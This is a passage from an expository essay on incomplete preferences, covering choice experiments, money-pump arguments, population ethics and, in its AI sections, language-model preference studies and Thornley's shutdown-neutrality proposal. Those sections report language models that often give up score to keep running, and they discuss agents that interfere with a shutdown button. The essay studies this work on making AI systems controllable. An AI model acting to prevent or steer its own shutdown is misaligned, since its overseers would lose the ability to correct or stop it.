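Nielsen and Rigotti also gave the same people the same comparisons but allowed only two answers. In 14% of the cases where someone had stated a strict preference, they now chose the other gamble. Counting these reversals as hidden incompleteness raises the share of people with incomplete preferences from 39% to 98%.

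That figure is suspect. With about 45 strict preferences per person, slips in 7% of them would be enough to give 96% of people at least one reversal. Even in easy questions, where one gamble paid more whatever happened, only 89% of answers favoured it. The pattern of reversals across gambles is better evidence. The more often some people answered "don't know" about a gamble, the more often others reversed themselves on it, with correlations of 0.83 and 0.80 for the two reference gambles. But near-ties could produce some of that correlation too.

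Nishimura and Ok offer a model that keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. It describes a person with two relations:

- ≿ contains the rankings that the person finds easy. It is a preorder and may be incomplete.
- R contains what an observer sees the person choose from pairs. It is complete, because the person always picks something, but it may go in circles.

Two conditions connect them. First, R must agree with every easy ranking, including the strict ones. Second, if someone chooses x over y, and y is easily at least as good as z, then they must choose x over z. Likewise, if x is easily at least as good as y, and they choose y over z, then they must choose x over z.

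Suppose a person chooses between jobs by picking the one that is better on more of three criteria, which are pay, commute and hours. Job A beats B on pay and commute, B beats C on pay and hours, and C beats A on hours and commute, so her choices form a circle. None of these choices is easy, because her criteria never all agree. If job D is worst on every criterion, she can easily reject it, and it is not part of the circle. In this model, a circle of three strict choices can't contain an easy one, because if x is easily better than y and she chooses y over z, she must be willing to choose x over z.

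Nishimura and Ok prove that every such pair of relations comes from a set of preorders. A ranking is easy if all the preorders agree on it, and x R y holds if at least one of them ranks x at least as high as y. This resembles unanimity among a set of utility functions, with a second relation to cover cases where the functions disagree.

The model shows why forced choices can't reveal incomparability. If someone's forced choices never go in circles, all her rankings may be easy, so that ≿ and R are the same. But the same choices are also possible if none of her rankings are easy and ≿ relates each outcome only to itself. Any ≿ between these extremes is possible too, if it meets the two conditions. When Nishimura and Ok infer the easy rankings from choices, they can identify only the largest set that fits, which means assuming as little indecision as the choices permit.

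Circular choices are weak evidence of incompleteness. In Nielsen and Rigotti's forced treatment, 29% of the intransitive patterns included a comparison that the person had elsewhere called a tie or declined to rank, compared with 22% of the transitive patterns. *Ever since Ellsberg*, a 2026 experiment on choice under uncertainty, finds incompleteness and intransitivity together and notes that no standard model of risky choice yet allows for both.

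Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025), in *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, give each option an upper and a lower utility, so that two options can overlap and go unranked. They show that even aggregate data, such as vote totals, can rule out that everyone has complete preferences if researchers also have a suitable instrumental variable, meaning an outside source of variation that lets them separate causes. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, reports joint work with Daniel Cajueiro on individual choices from everyday life. They find that when researchers can't pick the menus, checking whether the choices fit an incomplete preference is computationally hard.

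### Language models with two possible answers

The same limit applies to a well-known claim about AI systems. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to compare pairs drawn from 500 outcomes such as "You receive a pet parrot". They told each model to reply with only "A" or "B", repeated the questions with the options in both orders, and fitted a utility to each outcome, with some random variation. They report that larger models have more transitive and more complete preferences. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle.

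The transitivity result is a finding about R, but the claim about completeness relies on a proxy, namely how consistently a model chooses the same option across repetitions and rewordings. A program that always picked whichever outcome came first in the alphabet would get a perfect score on this proxy and would never produce a cycle. Mazeika and colleagues also test whether the rankings are meaningful, for instance by checking whether a model values a gamble at the average of its prizes, but none of these tests lets the model leave a pair unranked.

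Missing rankings might show up where a model isn't decisive. For some pairs, GPT-4o tended to answer "A" whichever outcome came first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to answer "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference. Their evidence is that counting such pairs as 50–50, rather than taking the letters at face value, makes the fitted utilities better at predicting other choices. This is good evidence that the letter doesn't reflect a preference between the outcomes, but it doesn't establish indifference, because a model with no ranking could produce the same improvement.

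The difference matters because *Utility Engineering* derives exchange rates from the fitted utilities, including rates between the lives of people of different religions. If some of the 50–50 pairs are incomparable rather than tied, those rates come partly from the fitting procedure, just as recording a tie between (3,1) and (1,3) would fix the weight on health.

A small-improvement test could distinguish indifference from incomparability. Researchers could take a pair of outcomes for which a model always answers "A", whichever outcome is labelled A, and add a small, clear benefit to one of them. If the model was indifferent, it should now choose the improved outcome in both orders. If it still always answers "A" after several such benefits, even though it reliably picks each improved outcome over the original version, then indifference is a poor description of its preferences. Researchers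 could also allow "I can't rank these" as an answer, as Nielsen and Rigotti did. They would need to interpret that answer carefully, because developers train chat models to decline some comparisons, and a model trained to refuse to rank two lives could still have a ranking that affects what it does.

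## Choosing with an incomplete ordering

Someone who can't rank bowling against a picnic still has to do something on Saturday. They can decline to answer in an experiment, but outside an experiment, declining to choose usually means accepting the default. A theory of choice for incomplete orderings therefore has to specify which options a person may pick when no option is best.

### Maximality and its rivals

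The usual rule is maximality, which allows any option as long as the person doesn't strictly prefer another available option to it. With a complete ordering, this means choosing an option at least as good as all the others. With an incomplete ordering there may be no such option, but a finite menu always contains a maximal one if the person's strict preferences don't go in a circle. For someone who has judged only that more health and more wealth are better, the (health, wealth) options (3,0), (0,3) and (1,1) are all maximal, because each has more of one good and less of the other than either alternative.

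The philosopher Isaac Levi defended a stricter rule, which allows only options that are best under at least one of a set of utility functions. Suppose these functions are the weighted averages of health and wealth, with weight a on health. Then (1,1) always scores 1, while (3,0) scores 3a and (0,3) scores 3(1 − a). For any a, at least one of the last two scores is 1.5 or more, so the rule excludes (1,1).

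This result depends on which functions are in the set. The set of all functions that never fall when health or wealth rises gives the same ordering of outcomes, but it includes "the smaller of health and wealth", under which (1,1) is best. So two people can agree on every ranking of outcomes and still differ, under the stricter rule, on what they may choose. If the person can flip a coin between (3,0) and (0,3), maximality with weighted averages also excludes (1,1), because the coin flip has an expected score of 1.5 whatever the weight, while (1,1) scores 1.

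Bradley (2015), in *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, proposes a rule for people whose preferences may not be transitive. Suppose a woman prefers £11 to a ten-pound note and is indifferent between the note and two fives, but has never compared £11 with two fives. Maximality permits any option that no other option beats, so it lets her choose the two fives. Bradley's rule, strong maximality, first removes the note because £11 beats it, then removes anything that ties with a removed option, which leaves only the £11. The two rules agree when preferences are transitive. Strong maximality always leaves something to choose if and only if the preferences are Suzumura consistent, which means that no chain of "at least as good as" rankings containing a strict preference leads back to its start.

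Choice rules can also disagree under uncertainty. Suppose a coin toss has put a bowling ticket in one closed box and a picnic ticket in the other, and someone then adds ten cents to the left box. However the coin landed, the left box contains one ticket plus ten cents, the right box contains the other ticket, and neither is better. Statewise maximality, a rule that checks each possibility separately, therefore allows choosing the right box. But both boxes have the same chance of each ticket and only the left one has the money, so a rule that compares the boxes' overall prospects favors the left box.

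Francis and Gustafsson (2025), in *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, argue for taking the left box. They rely on transitivity, the sure-thing principle (if one option is better however an uncertain event turns out, it is better overall), and the claim that people may reason from probabilities at least when incomparability isn't involved. Anyone who ranks lotteries by expected utility under a set of utility functions should agree, because every function that values ten cents gives the left box a higher expected utility.

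### A series of harmless trades

Maximality has a well-known problem when choices come one after another. Let A+ be the picnic at the old tram fare, A be the picnic at a fare ten cents higher, and B be bowling. The person prefers A+ to A and can't compare either with B.

1. The person has A+, and someone offers B in exchange. Neither is better, so maximality allows the swap.
2. The person has B, and someone offers A. Again neither is better, so maximality allows this swap too.
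3. The person now has A, which is worse by their own lights than the A+ they started with.

Philosophers call a series of trades like this a money pump. The loss can be much larger than ten cents. For the person whose weight on health lies between 0.3 and 0.6, (h,1) and (1,3) are incomparable whenever health h is between about 2.33 and 5.67. This person may swap (5.6,1) for (1,3) and then (1,3) for (2.4,1), losing 3.2 levels of health. They wouldn't accept (2.3,1) for (1,3), but a new alternative can lead them to lose more. They may swap (2.4,1) for (1,1.7), and then (1,1.7) for (1.5,1).

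However, the person never had to accept any of these trades. Sami Petersen's *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023) distinguishes forcing money pumps, where preferences compel a sure loss, from non-forcing ones, where they only allow it. Someone who strictly prefers x to y, y to z and z to x is vulnerable to a forcing money pump. Petersen proves that, under certainty, an agent with Suzumura-consistent preferences is not vulnerable to forcing money pumps, even if it never looks ahead.

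A person can block the non-forcing kind with a rule never to choose anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up A+ for B, they refuse A because A is worse than A+. They still can't compare A with B, and they could have accepted A if they had started with B.

Johan Gustafsson, who defends money-pump arguments for completeness in his book *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), objects to rules of this kind. He thinks preferences are already defective if they permit a loss, and he rejects using memory to repair the defect. Under his principle of decision-tree separability, which choices are rational now depends only on what the person can still reach. The person who gave up A+ can no longer have it, so if choosing A is rational for someone who started with B, it is also rational for this person.

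Separability is attractive, since it also explains why nobody should sit through a bad film just because the ticket was expensive. But the argument for completeness depends on accepting it. The money pump shows that an agent can't have gaps in its preferences, follow both maximality and separability, and still be protected from loss. Someone with a complete ordering can keep separability without giving up maximality or protection from loss, while someone who thinks that some outcomes are incomparable has a good reason to give it up. Elliott Thornley, a philosopher at MIT, adds that for AI systems the question is what they will actually do, not what rationality requires of them. A system with a memory can take its earlier choices into account.

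### What Petersen proved

Petersen's dynamic strong maximality adapts the simple rule for agents that plan. The agent first keeps all the available plans that pass strong maximality now. It then picks any of these that wasn't worse than another of them at an earlier point. In the picnic example, a plan that ends with A is worse than the plan of refusing both trades, which ends with A+. The agent therefore ends up with A+ or B, never A. The second step only narrows the choice among acceptable plans, so the agent never has to choose against its preferences.

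Philosophers disagree about how a rational agent should plan, so Petersen considers three methods. A naive agent picks its favourite plan and reconsiders at every step. A sophisticated agent works backwards from the last choice, predicting what it would do at each point. A resolute agent picks a plan at the start and sticks to it.

| How the agent plans | What it faces | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead, strong maximality | Certainty | Its preferences never compel a sure loss |
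| Naive, Petersen's rule | Certainty | It never ends with an outcome worse than another it could have reached |
| Naive, Petersen's rule | Uncertainty, if the chance of an event doesn't depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards | It never has reason to regret its plan in light of its earlier preferences |
| Sophisticated, strong maximality alone | Certainty | It can still miss a sure gain |
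| Sophisticated, Petersen's rule | Certainty or uncertainty | It avoids sure losses and takes sure gains |
| Resolute | Certainty or uncertainty | The same protection, by construction |

The theorems require Suzumura consistency but not transitivity, and they hold however many choices the agent faces. For choices under uncertainty, Petersen assumes that the agent has precise probabilities. The condition in the third row fails when, for example, someone has already predicted the agent's later choice and acted on the prediction.

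These theorems apply to agents that follow a particular rule, but they don't show that every agent with incomplete preferences will follow it. For example, an agent that accepts each maximal trade with probability 1/2 still goes from A+ to A a quarter of the time.

The agent also has to foresee its choices, or at least give the possible ones some probability. Suppose it believes it is making a single choice between A+ and B, takes B, and is then unexpectedly offered A. Petersen extends the rule to such cases by forbidding the agent to pick an option if it knew it could have had a better one earlier. The agent must now keep B because it could have had A+, even though A and B are incomparable.

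Trammelling occurs when earlier choices remove an agent's freedom to pick either of two incomparable options. Petersen proves that no trammelling occurs if unforeseen choices bring no new outcomes. If they bring new ones, the agent stays free to choose among outcomes that are incomparable with one another and that no outcome beats. Both results require that the decisions involve no chance events, and the second also requires transitive preferences.

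Another theorem limits how far trammelling can go when outcomes fall into separate classes, with every pair ranked within a class and no pair ranked across classes. In that case, at least one outcome from each class remains a free choice. "More is better" doesn't meet this condition, because (3,0) and (0,3) are each comparable with (0,0) but not with each other.

### Reasons to commit in advance

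John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment, argue that incomplete preferences tend to disappear in practice. In *Why Not Subagents?*, they describe someone who prefers pepperoni pizza to mushroom but has no preference between anchovy and either of them. Anchovy can't be tied with both, because pepperoni ranks above mushroom. They think of such an agent as a committee whose members each have a utility function, and they expect the members to make deals that fill in the missing preferences.

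A simple case shows why a deal could be attractive. Half the time, the agent has a mushroom pizza and someone offers anchovy. The other half, it has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni. An agent that keeps what it has unless the offer is better refuses both trades. There are four plans in all:

| Plan | What the agent gets | When this plan is best |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse both trades | Half mushroom, half anchovy | Never |
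| Accept both | Half anchovy, half pepperoni | Anchovy is worth something between the other two |
| Accept only the anchovy | Always anchovy | Anchovy is worth at least as much as pepperoni |
| Accept only the pepperoni | Half mushroom, half pepperoni | Anchovy is worth no more than mushroom |

Accepting both is better than refusing both, whatever anchovy is worth, because the chance of anchovy stays the same and pepperoni replaces mushroom. So an agent that would otherwise refuse both has a reason to commit in advance to accepting both. It will then behave as if anchovy ranked between mushroom and pepperoni.

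Under Petersen's rule, the agent rejects the first plan without needing a separate commitment, and it may follow any of the other three. Each of those three is a plan that some agent with a complete ranking would also follow. In the comments on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Wentworth objects that the rule only moves the trammelling to the start, since the agent acts as though it had complete preferences once it has picked a plan.

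Petersen replies that this confuses what an agent does with what its preferences require. He imagines a mule that can't compare hay with water. Once it starts walking towards the hay, anyone can predict where it will end up, but the mule was free to choose the water and still has no preference between them. Assuming a complete ranking also leads to wrong predictions about new menus. If we explain an agent's behaviour by saying it ranks pepperoni and anchovy equally, we should expect it always to choose a slightly better anchovy pizza over pepperoni. But if it can't compare the two, it may still choose pepperoni.

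Petersen and Wentworth both describe the pizza case correctly. Petersen has proved that an agent can avoid losses even if its preferences don't require one particular plan. Wentworth is right that someone who sees the agent carry out only one plan may be unable to tell it from an agent with complete preferences. He also claims more broadly that any agent with incomplete preferences would commit to acting as the committee would after making its deals, though he says he has never worked through the maths. This broader claim is plausible for an agent that refuses every trade it doesn't strictly prefer, but an agent that follows Petersen's rule has already excluded every plan it would want to commit itself against.

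Wentworth and Lorell use "no preference" to mean that an agent keeps whatever it has, whereas Thornley, in *The Shutdown Problem*, uses it to mean that the agent sometimes chooses one option and sometimes the other. Only an agent that always keeps what it has is certain to miss the gain in the pizza case.

### An agent with no preference about when it stops

Thornley wants to use incomplete preferences to build AI agents that people can turn off. A useful agent might resist shutdown because it can achieve more by running longer. An agent that prefers shutdown might misbehave to get people to turn it off. Thornley therefore wants an agent with no incentive to cause or prevent its own shutdown.

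He gives a short proof that complete preferences make this difficult. Suppose the agent prefers a long run in which it earns $2 to a long run in which it earns $1, as it must to be useful. Now compare both with a short run. If the agent's preferences are complete and it has no preference between the short run and the $1 run, it ranks the two as equally good, so it must prefer the $2 run to the short one. If it instead has no preference between the short run and the $2 run, it must prefer the short run to the $1 run. Either way, it prefers some runs to others of a different length, and may have a reason to change how long it runs.

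An agent with incomplete preferences can avoid this by ranking runs only against others of the same length. Thornley argues that, given some further conditions, such an agent will be neutral, meaning that the agent will never pay to make one length more likely than another. Suppose it earns $2 in a short run and $6 in a long one, each with probability 1/2, and can pay $1 to raise the chance of the long run to 90%. Paying would raise its expected earnings from $4 to $4.60, after subtracting the $1. A neutral agent declines, because it would earn a dollar less whether the run was short or long.

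Trammelling could undermine this. In the shutdown case, the mushroom pizza corresponds to a long run in which the agent achieves little, pepperoni to a long run in which it achieves a lot, and anchovy to early shutdown. The plan of accepting both trades then means causing shutdown when the long run would be unproductive and preventing it when the run would be productive. The overall chance of early shutdown is still one half, but the agent interferes with the button every time. If interfering uses no resources, a neutral agent favours this plan, because the long runs get better and nothing gets worse. Wentworth raises this worry in the discussion with Petersen.

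Thornley answers that trammelling can only turn gaps into preferences, not reverse a preference the agent already has. He expects that resisting shutdown will always use up some time, energy or computing power, so the agent should already strictly prefer not to resist.

That answer works well for a single act of resistance that makes runs of every length a little worse, but less well for selective interference. If interfering makes the short runs slightly worse while selection makes the long runs much better, neither plan is better at both lengths, so neutrality gives the agent no reason to interfere but also no reason not to. To exclude such plans, Thornley needs a stronger premise, which appears in his later work: for every way of resisting shutdown, there is a way of allowing it that is at least as good at every length and better at one. An agent that resists only when it has something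 valuable to finish seems to be a counterexample to this premise. Another commenter noted that a system with idle capacity might be able to tamper with the button without giving anything up.

### Training agents to choose at random

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2025), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, tested a way of training such agents. Their agents moved around small grids collecting coins. In the main example, a run ended after four steps unless the agent pressed a button that added four more. The best coin the agent could collect was worth 2 in a short run and 3 in a long run.

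The training method rewards an agent less for repeating the same run length. In the i-th run of a series, collecting a coin of value c earns

λ^(N − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here N is the number of earlier runs of the same length, k is the number of available lengths and m is the most the agent could collect at that length. The constant λ was 0.9. If the agent's first two runs were short, the formula multiplies its reward in the third run by 0.9 if that run is short and by about 1.11 if it is long. The agent can't tell which run it is in, so it can't alternate between short and long runs. Thornley and colleagues prove that any policy that maximizes expected reward chooses each length with equal probability and collects as much as possible at the chosen length.

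Ten agents trained with this reward and ten with an ordinary one, for 131,072 runs each. The measure of neutrality was the entropy of the run lengths, which is 1 for an even split and 0 if the agent always chooses the same length. Neutrality averaged 0.99 with the new reward and 0.20 with the ordinary one. Usefulness, the share of available coins collected at the chosen length, averaged 0.90 and 0.94, respectively.

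The similar usefulness scores don't show the full loss in coins. They measure performance relative to the length of the run, as *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) points out about a follow-up that uses the same kind of measure. An agent that gets 2 coins in half its runs and 3 in the other half averages 2.5, while one that always presses the button gets 3. Thornley and colleagues chose this measure because rewarding total coins would teach the agent to prefer long runs. They expect neutral agents to be useful in the ordinary sense too, but this experiment doesn't test that.

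In another test they varied the value of one coin from 0.01 to 100, kept the other at 1, and left out the division by m. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values between 0.1 and 10, although a score of 0.5 can mean a split as uneven as 89 to 11. This suggests that designers need only a rough estimate of what an agent can achieve at each length. Each agent trained with only one coin value, so the test doesn't show that a single agent would ignore an improvement, as an agent with a real gap would.

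The experiment also left out the choice that matters most for safety, which is whether to give something up to change the chance of shutdown. Thornley and colleagues argue that an agent that chooses lengths at random wouldn't do this, because it would be like deciding to flip a coin and then paying to bias it. They call the fuller argument "somewhat speculative".

### Language models that can pay to keep running

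In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models. Their April abstract reported near-maximum neutrality for one language model. In an update on 7 October 2026, they reported that some of the earlier language-model results were partly due to the order of the options, the same kind of effect that made GPT-4o favour answer "A". They reran the experiments with larger models, random option order and some reasoning before each answer.

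The neural networks trained with the new reward scored about 0.75 for neutrality in grids not used in training, while the ordinary networks scored 0. The new-reward networks were also 11% or 17% more useful at the chosen length, depending on the training algorithm. The ordinary networks had done better in the training grids, and the team suspects that random choice kept the new-reward networks from overfitting to those grids.

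The language models answered questions about tasks such as analysing a dataset, choosing both when to shut down and how good the work should be. Training used 2,048 prompts, and the test used 500 prompts from new kinds of task. With ordinary training, the four models scored between 0.02 and 0.06 for neutrality. With the new reward, they scored between 0.65 (Granite 4.2 8B) and 0.88 (gpt-oss-20b). With eight answers per prompt, a perfectly even chooser would average about 0.90, so only gpt-oss-20b came close to an even split. All the models almost always chose the better work for the shutdown time they picked.

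A second test let the models give up some of their score to make it more likely that shutdown would come later. As in the example with dollars, this trade lowered the score at each length but raised the expected score. A neutral model would never make the trade. The last two columns come from a follow-up test in which the gain in expected score was small.

| Share of answers that pay to run longer | Ordinary training | New reward | Small gain, ordinary | Small gain, new reward |
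|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

The new reward made every model pay less often, although no training prompt involved shutdown probabilities. Increased randomness doesn't explain the whole effect. Random noise moves answers towards 50%, but Qwen and Granite fell below 50% on the small-gain test. The trained models still influenced shutdown in 95% to 100% of answers when doing so improved the score at one length without lowering it at the other. Directly raising the untrained Qwen model's randomness barely changed how often it paid, although no setting made it as random as the new training did.

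Even so, on the main test all four models gave something up to keep running in at least about two thirds of their answers. They did so less often when the gain in expected score was small. A neutral agent would ignore that gain, since it comes only from making the longer run more likely. The trained models seem to have learned to choose at random when asked directly about run lengths, while still treating a longer run with a higher score as worth giving something up for.

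## Plausible comparisons that conflict in a complete ordering

On the grid of health and wealth, "more is better" left trade-offs unranked but never led to a contradiction. In population ethics, which compares outcomes that contain different numbers of people, judgements that each look plausible can conflict once every pair of outcomes needs a ranking. The best-known case is the mere addition paradox, from Derek Parfit's book *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

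### Three populations

Suppose a number measures how well each person's whole life goes, with positive numbers for lives worth living. Compare three possible populations:

| Population | Members | Total welfare | Average | Equal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 80 | 80,000 | 80 | yes |
| A+ | 1,000 people at 80 and 1,000 at 20 | 100,000 | 50 | no |
| B | 2,000 people at 55 | 110,000 | 55 | yes |

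The original thousand people are exactly as well off in A+ as in A. The extra people have lives worth living, and we can suppose that they live on a distant island and affect nobody else. It is hard to believe that their existence makes the world worse. The claim that A+ is no worse than A is weaker than Armstrong's example judgement that n + 1 people is better than n people, which would put A+ above A.

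B has a higher total than A+, a higher average and no inequality. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng held that a higher average and more equality are enough to make one of two equally large populations better, a principle that Rocché, in *About the Badness of Existence and the Prospect of Extinction*, lists among the sources of the paradox. The argument then runs:

1. A+ is not worse than A.
2. B is better than A+.
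3. If the ordering is complete, A+ is at least as good as A. The only alternative is that A is better, which step 1 rules out.
4. By transitivity, B is better than A.

Step 3 only turns "not worse" into "at least as good". It adds no opinion about people or their welfare, but without it, we can't use transitivity to get from A to B.

We can repeat the move. Each round doubles the population by adding people with a quarter of the existing people's welfare, then gives everyone the same welfare, slightly above the new average.

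| Rounds | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 1 | 2,000 | 55 |
| 4 | 16,000 | 17.9 |
| 8 | 256,000 | 4.0 |
| 12 | 4,096,000 | 0.9 |

In a complete ordering that accepts both judgements at every round, the last population, Z, is better than A, although lives in Z are barely worth living. Parfit called this kind of result the Repugnant Conclusion. His version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* (2006), starts with at least ten billion people who have a very high quality of life.

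The two judgements seem plausible for different reasons. We judge that A+ is not worse than A because no individual loses anything. But if we describe the populations by total, average and equality, going from A to A+ is a trade-off, since the total rises while the other two get worse. B is better than A+ on all three features, but going from A+ to B is a trade-off between individuals, because a thousand people each lose 25 while another thousand each gain 35. So no single list of features makes both comparisons a matter of dominance.

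Some philosophers therefore reject step 1. Arrhenius (1999), in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions*, reports that Parfit privately doubted it for cases where the added people are much worse off than the rest. But rejecting step 1 means that adding people who are glad to be alive and harm nobody can make a world worse.

### Leaving A and B unranked

An incomplete ordering can include both judgements without ranking B above A. *Critical Levels, Critical Ranges, and Imprecise Exchange Rates in Population Axiology* (Thornley 2022) describes a family of rules that allow this, though Thornley prefers another approach. A critical-level rule subtracts a fixed level c from each person's welfare and adds up the results. With c = 0, this is total utilitarianism, which ranks populations by total welfare. A critical-range rule uses many values of c and ranks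 two populations only when every value gives the same ranking, as with a set of utility functions.

In the example:

- A+ is better than A if c is below 20 and worse if c is above 20.
- B is better than A if c is below 30 and worse if c is above 30.
- B is better than A+ by 10,000, whatever c is.

If c ranges from 0 to 40, B beats A+, while A is incomparable with both. The argument stops at step 3.

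Dropping completeness gives critics of the Repugnant Conclusion less than they probably want. B still can't be worse than A. If it were, A would be better than B, and B is better than A+, so A would be better than A+, which contradicts step 1. Similarly, if adding 4,095,000 people at welfare 0.5 to A in a single step doesn't make things worse, and then putting everyone at 0.9 makes them better, Z is not worse than A. Dropping completeness therefore avoids the conclusion that Z is better than A, but anyone who wants to say that A is better than Z still has to give up one of these two judgements.

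A critical-range rule can put A above Z if the range starts higher, say at 5. But adding someone at welfare 4 then makes the world worse, although that person's life is worth living. Adding 86 such people is worse than adding one person at −80, whose life is terrible. Thornley shows that any such gap between "worth living" and "worth adding" leads to some version of this result, which Arrhenius named the Sadistic Conclusion.

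The other drawback is practical. Maximality gives a government no guidance in choosing between a policy that leads to A and one that leads to B, since it permits either. If c can be as low as 0, maximality also permits every addition on the way to Z, so an agent that looks only one step ahead could end up at Z without ever judging it better than A.

But c makes no difference when two populations are the same size, because the rule subtracts the same amount from both. So critical-range rules still identify the best treatment for a fixed group of patients.

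### Neutral additions that cancel losses

John Broome doubts that many important choices are like that. In *Should We Value Population?* (Broome, 2005), he points out that safer roads save people who go on to have children and grandchildren, and these descendants may eventually outnumber the people saved. Yet economists who estimate the value of road safety almost never count the descendants' welfare. Broome traces this to a common intuition that adding a person is ethically neutral over a wide range of welfare levels.

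By the small-improvement argument, "neutral" can't mean "equally good" here, since adding someone at 30 is better than adding the same person at 20. So if there is a neutral range, the world with the extra person and the world without must be incomparable.

Broome's main objection is that this neutrality is "greedy". Suppose a man lives to eighty in the first outcome but only to sixty in the second, which contains an extra woman whose welfare is in the neutral range. A bad change combined with a neutral one ought to be bad. Yet we can reach the second outcome by first adding the woman at a lower level of welfare, which isn't worse, and then raising her welfare while shortening the man's life, which can be an improvement. In that case, the second outcome isn't worse than the first, despite the man's loss.

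Under the critical-range rule with c from 0 to 40, adding 1,000 people at welfare 20 to population A cancels any gain or loss of less than 20 for each of the original people. Adding just over 4,000 such people cancels a drop in each original person's welfare from 80 to 0, which removes everything that made their lives worth living.

Thornley strengthens the objection by comparing a very good population, a million people at welfare 80, with a very bad one, a million people at −80. If we add more than eight million people at welfare 20 to the good population, the rule no longer ranks it above the bad one, even though everyone in the good population has a life worth living and everyone in the bad one would be better off never having lived.

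Broome applies this to global warming, which he expected to kill tens of millions of people and to change the size of the population for centuries. If the change in population is neutral but greedy, it could neutralize the badness of the deaths, and we would have to conclude that global warming is probably neither good nor bad. Broome finds this absurd and rejects the neutral range. He accepts that we then have to put a value on changes in population, and that this value might even outweigh the deaths. He suggests that part of the intuition may survive as a claim about responsibility, since a couple may do nothing wrong by not having a child even if the child would have made the world better.

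Wlodek Rabinowicz (2009) defends the neutral range in *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality*, arguing that the objection depends on two meanings of "neutral". An addition that leaves the value of the world unchanged couldn't cancel a loss. But an addition that makes the world neither better nor worse may still change how it compares with other worlds, so there is no reason to expect that it can't cancel a loss.

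He also argues that Broome's theory does no better. Broome thinks there is one neutral level, but its location is vague. Suppose two people at 30 and 40 both fall to 3, and a hundred people come into existence at 3. If the neutral level is 1, this change is an improvement, and if it is 3, the change is a disaster. If both levels are acceptable ways of making the theory precise, Broome has to say it is indeterminate whether the change is bad. Broome concedes that his view and Rabinowicz's leave us with much the same practical problem.

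Rabinowicz's reply shows that greedy neutrality is consistent, but doesn't make the view any more useful. If adding four or five thousand people prevents an ordering from determining whether a thousand others' loss of eighty points of welfare is bad, the ordering will also fail to settle many of the largest decisions. Arrhenius, Budolfson and Spears (2020), in *Does Climate Change Policy Depend Importantly on Population Ethics?*, argue against the more general worry that disagreement about population leaves us not knowing which climate policies to pursue.

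### A contradiction without completeness

Leaving pairs unranked has avoided contradiction so far, but whether it does depends on how we state the judgements. In 1999, Gustaf Arrhenius proved that no preorder of populations, even an incomplete one, satisfies all five of his conditions.

The proof needs five populations. The sizes here are illustrative, since the conditions guarantee only that some suitable sizes exist:

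- F: 1,100 people at 80 and one at −1
- G: 1,000 people at 80 and 101 at 3
- H: 1,001,100 people at 3
- J: 1,001,100 people at 2
- K: 1,100 people at 80 and 1,000,000 at 1

Each condition requires one comparison. The last column gives a rule that breaks that condition but satisfies the other four.

| Required comparison | Condition in plain words | Rule that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| F is at least as good as G | **Non-extreme priority.** Sparing one person a slightly bad life doesn't justify reducing enough people from excellent lives to barely good ones. | Rank by the worst-off person |
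| G is at least as good as H | **Quality addition.** Adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding any number of lives barely worth living. | Rank by total welfare |
| H is better than J | **Egalitarian dominance.** Of two equally large populations, a perfectly equal one is better if all its members are better off than anyone in the other. | Call all populations equally good |
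| J is at least as good as K | **Inequality aversion.** If the worst off are numerous enough, bringing everyone to the same level, slightly above theirs, is at least as good as leaving the best off where they are. | Rank by the best-off person |
| K is at least as good as F | **Non-sadism.** Adding people with good lives is at least as good as adding people with bad ones, whatever their numbers. | Subtract a critical level of 10 and add up |

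By transitivity, F is better than itself.

The proof does not assume completeness, because four of the conditions use "at least as good as" where the mere addition argument used only "not worse". An incomplete ordering can avoid the conflict if some of these conditions are weakened. With c from 0 to 40, the critical-range rule leaves G and H unranked, and also K and F, but keeps the other three comparisons. Weakening quality addition this way seems tolerable. Weakening non-sadism is harder to accept, because it means that adding a million people with lives just worth living is no better than adding one person with a slightly bad life.

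Arrhenius later found a version with weaker conditions (*The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, 2011). Non-sadism now requires only that there is some number of bad lives, at some level of welfare, that is never a better addition than any number of good lives. Quality addition now rules out a much worse trade, in which lives barely worth living make up for both the loss of excellent lives and any amount of terrible suffering. People who accept the Repugnant Conclusion can therefore still find the theorem troubling.

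That version assumes that a finite number of slight steps connects any two levels of welfare, and some philosophers avoid the contradiction by denying this. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in the theorem that Arrhenius favours most. According to Arrhenius, giving up transitivity doesn't help much, because he can restate the conditions as claims about what people ought to choose. They then lead to a situation in which every available action is wrong.

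### One objective for a powerful system

Peter Eckersley's *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) uses results like these to argue that any system that ranks all outcomes by a single objective will violate at least one of the conditions, and that a powerful system might do so on a large scale. Eckersley has in mind software that allocates doctors' time or assesses prisoners' risk of reoffending, as well as autonomous weapons and more general AI systems. Such systems trade off the length and quality of some people's lives against those of others, even if they never explicitly compare whole populations.

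Eckersley considers several ways to resolve the conflict. Learning the objective from people doesn't remove it, because their comparisons of pairs of outcomes will reflect it. Combining total and average welfare at a fixed exchange rate may work for today's population, but the average stops mattering if the population grows enough. A designer could accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as some philosophers accept the Repugnant Conclusion, but Eckersley thinks it would be irresponsible to build one into a high-stakes system while people disagree so much about which to accept.

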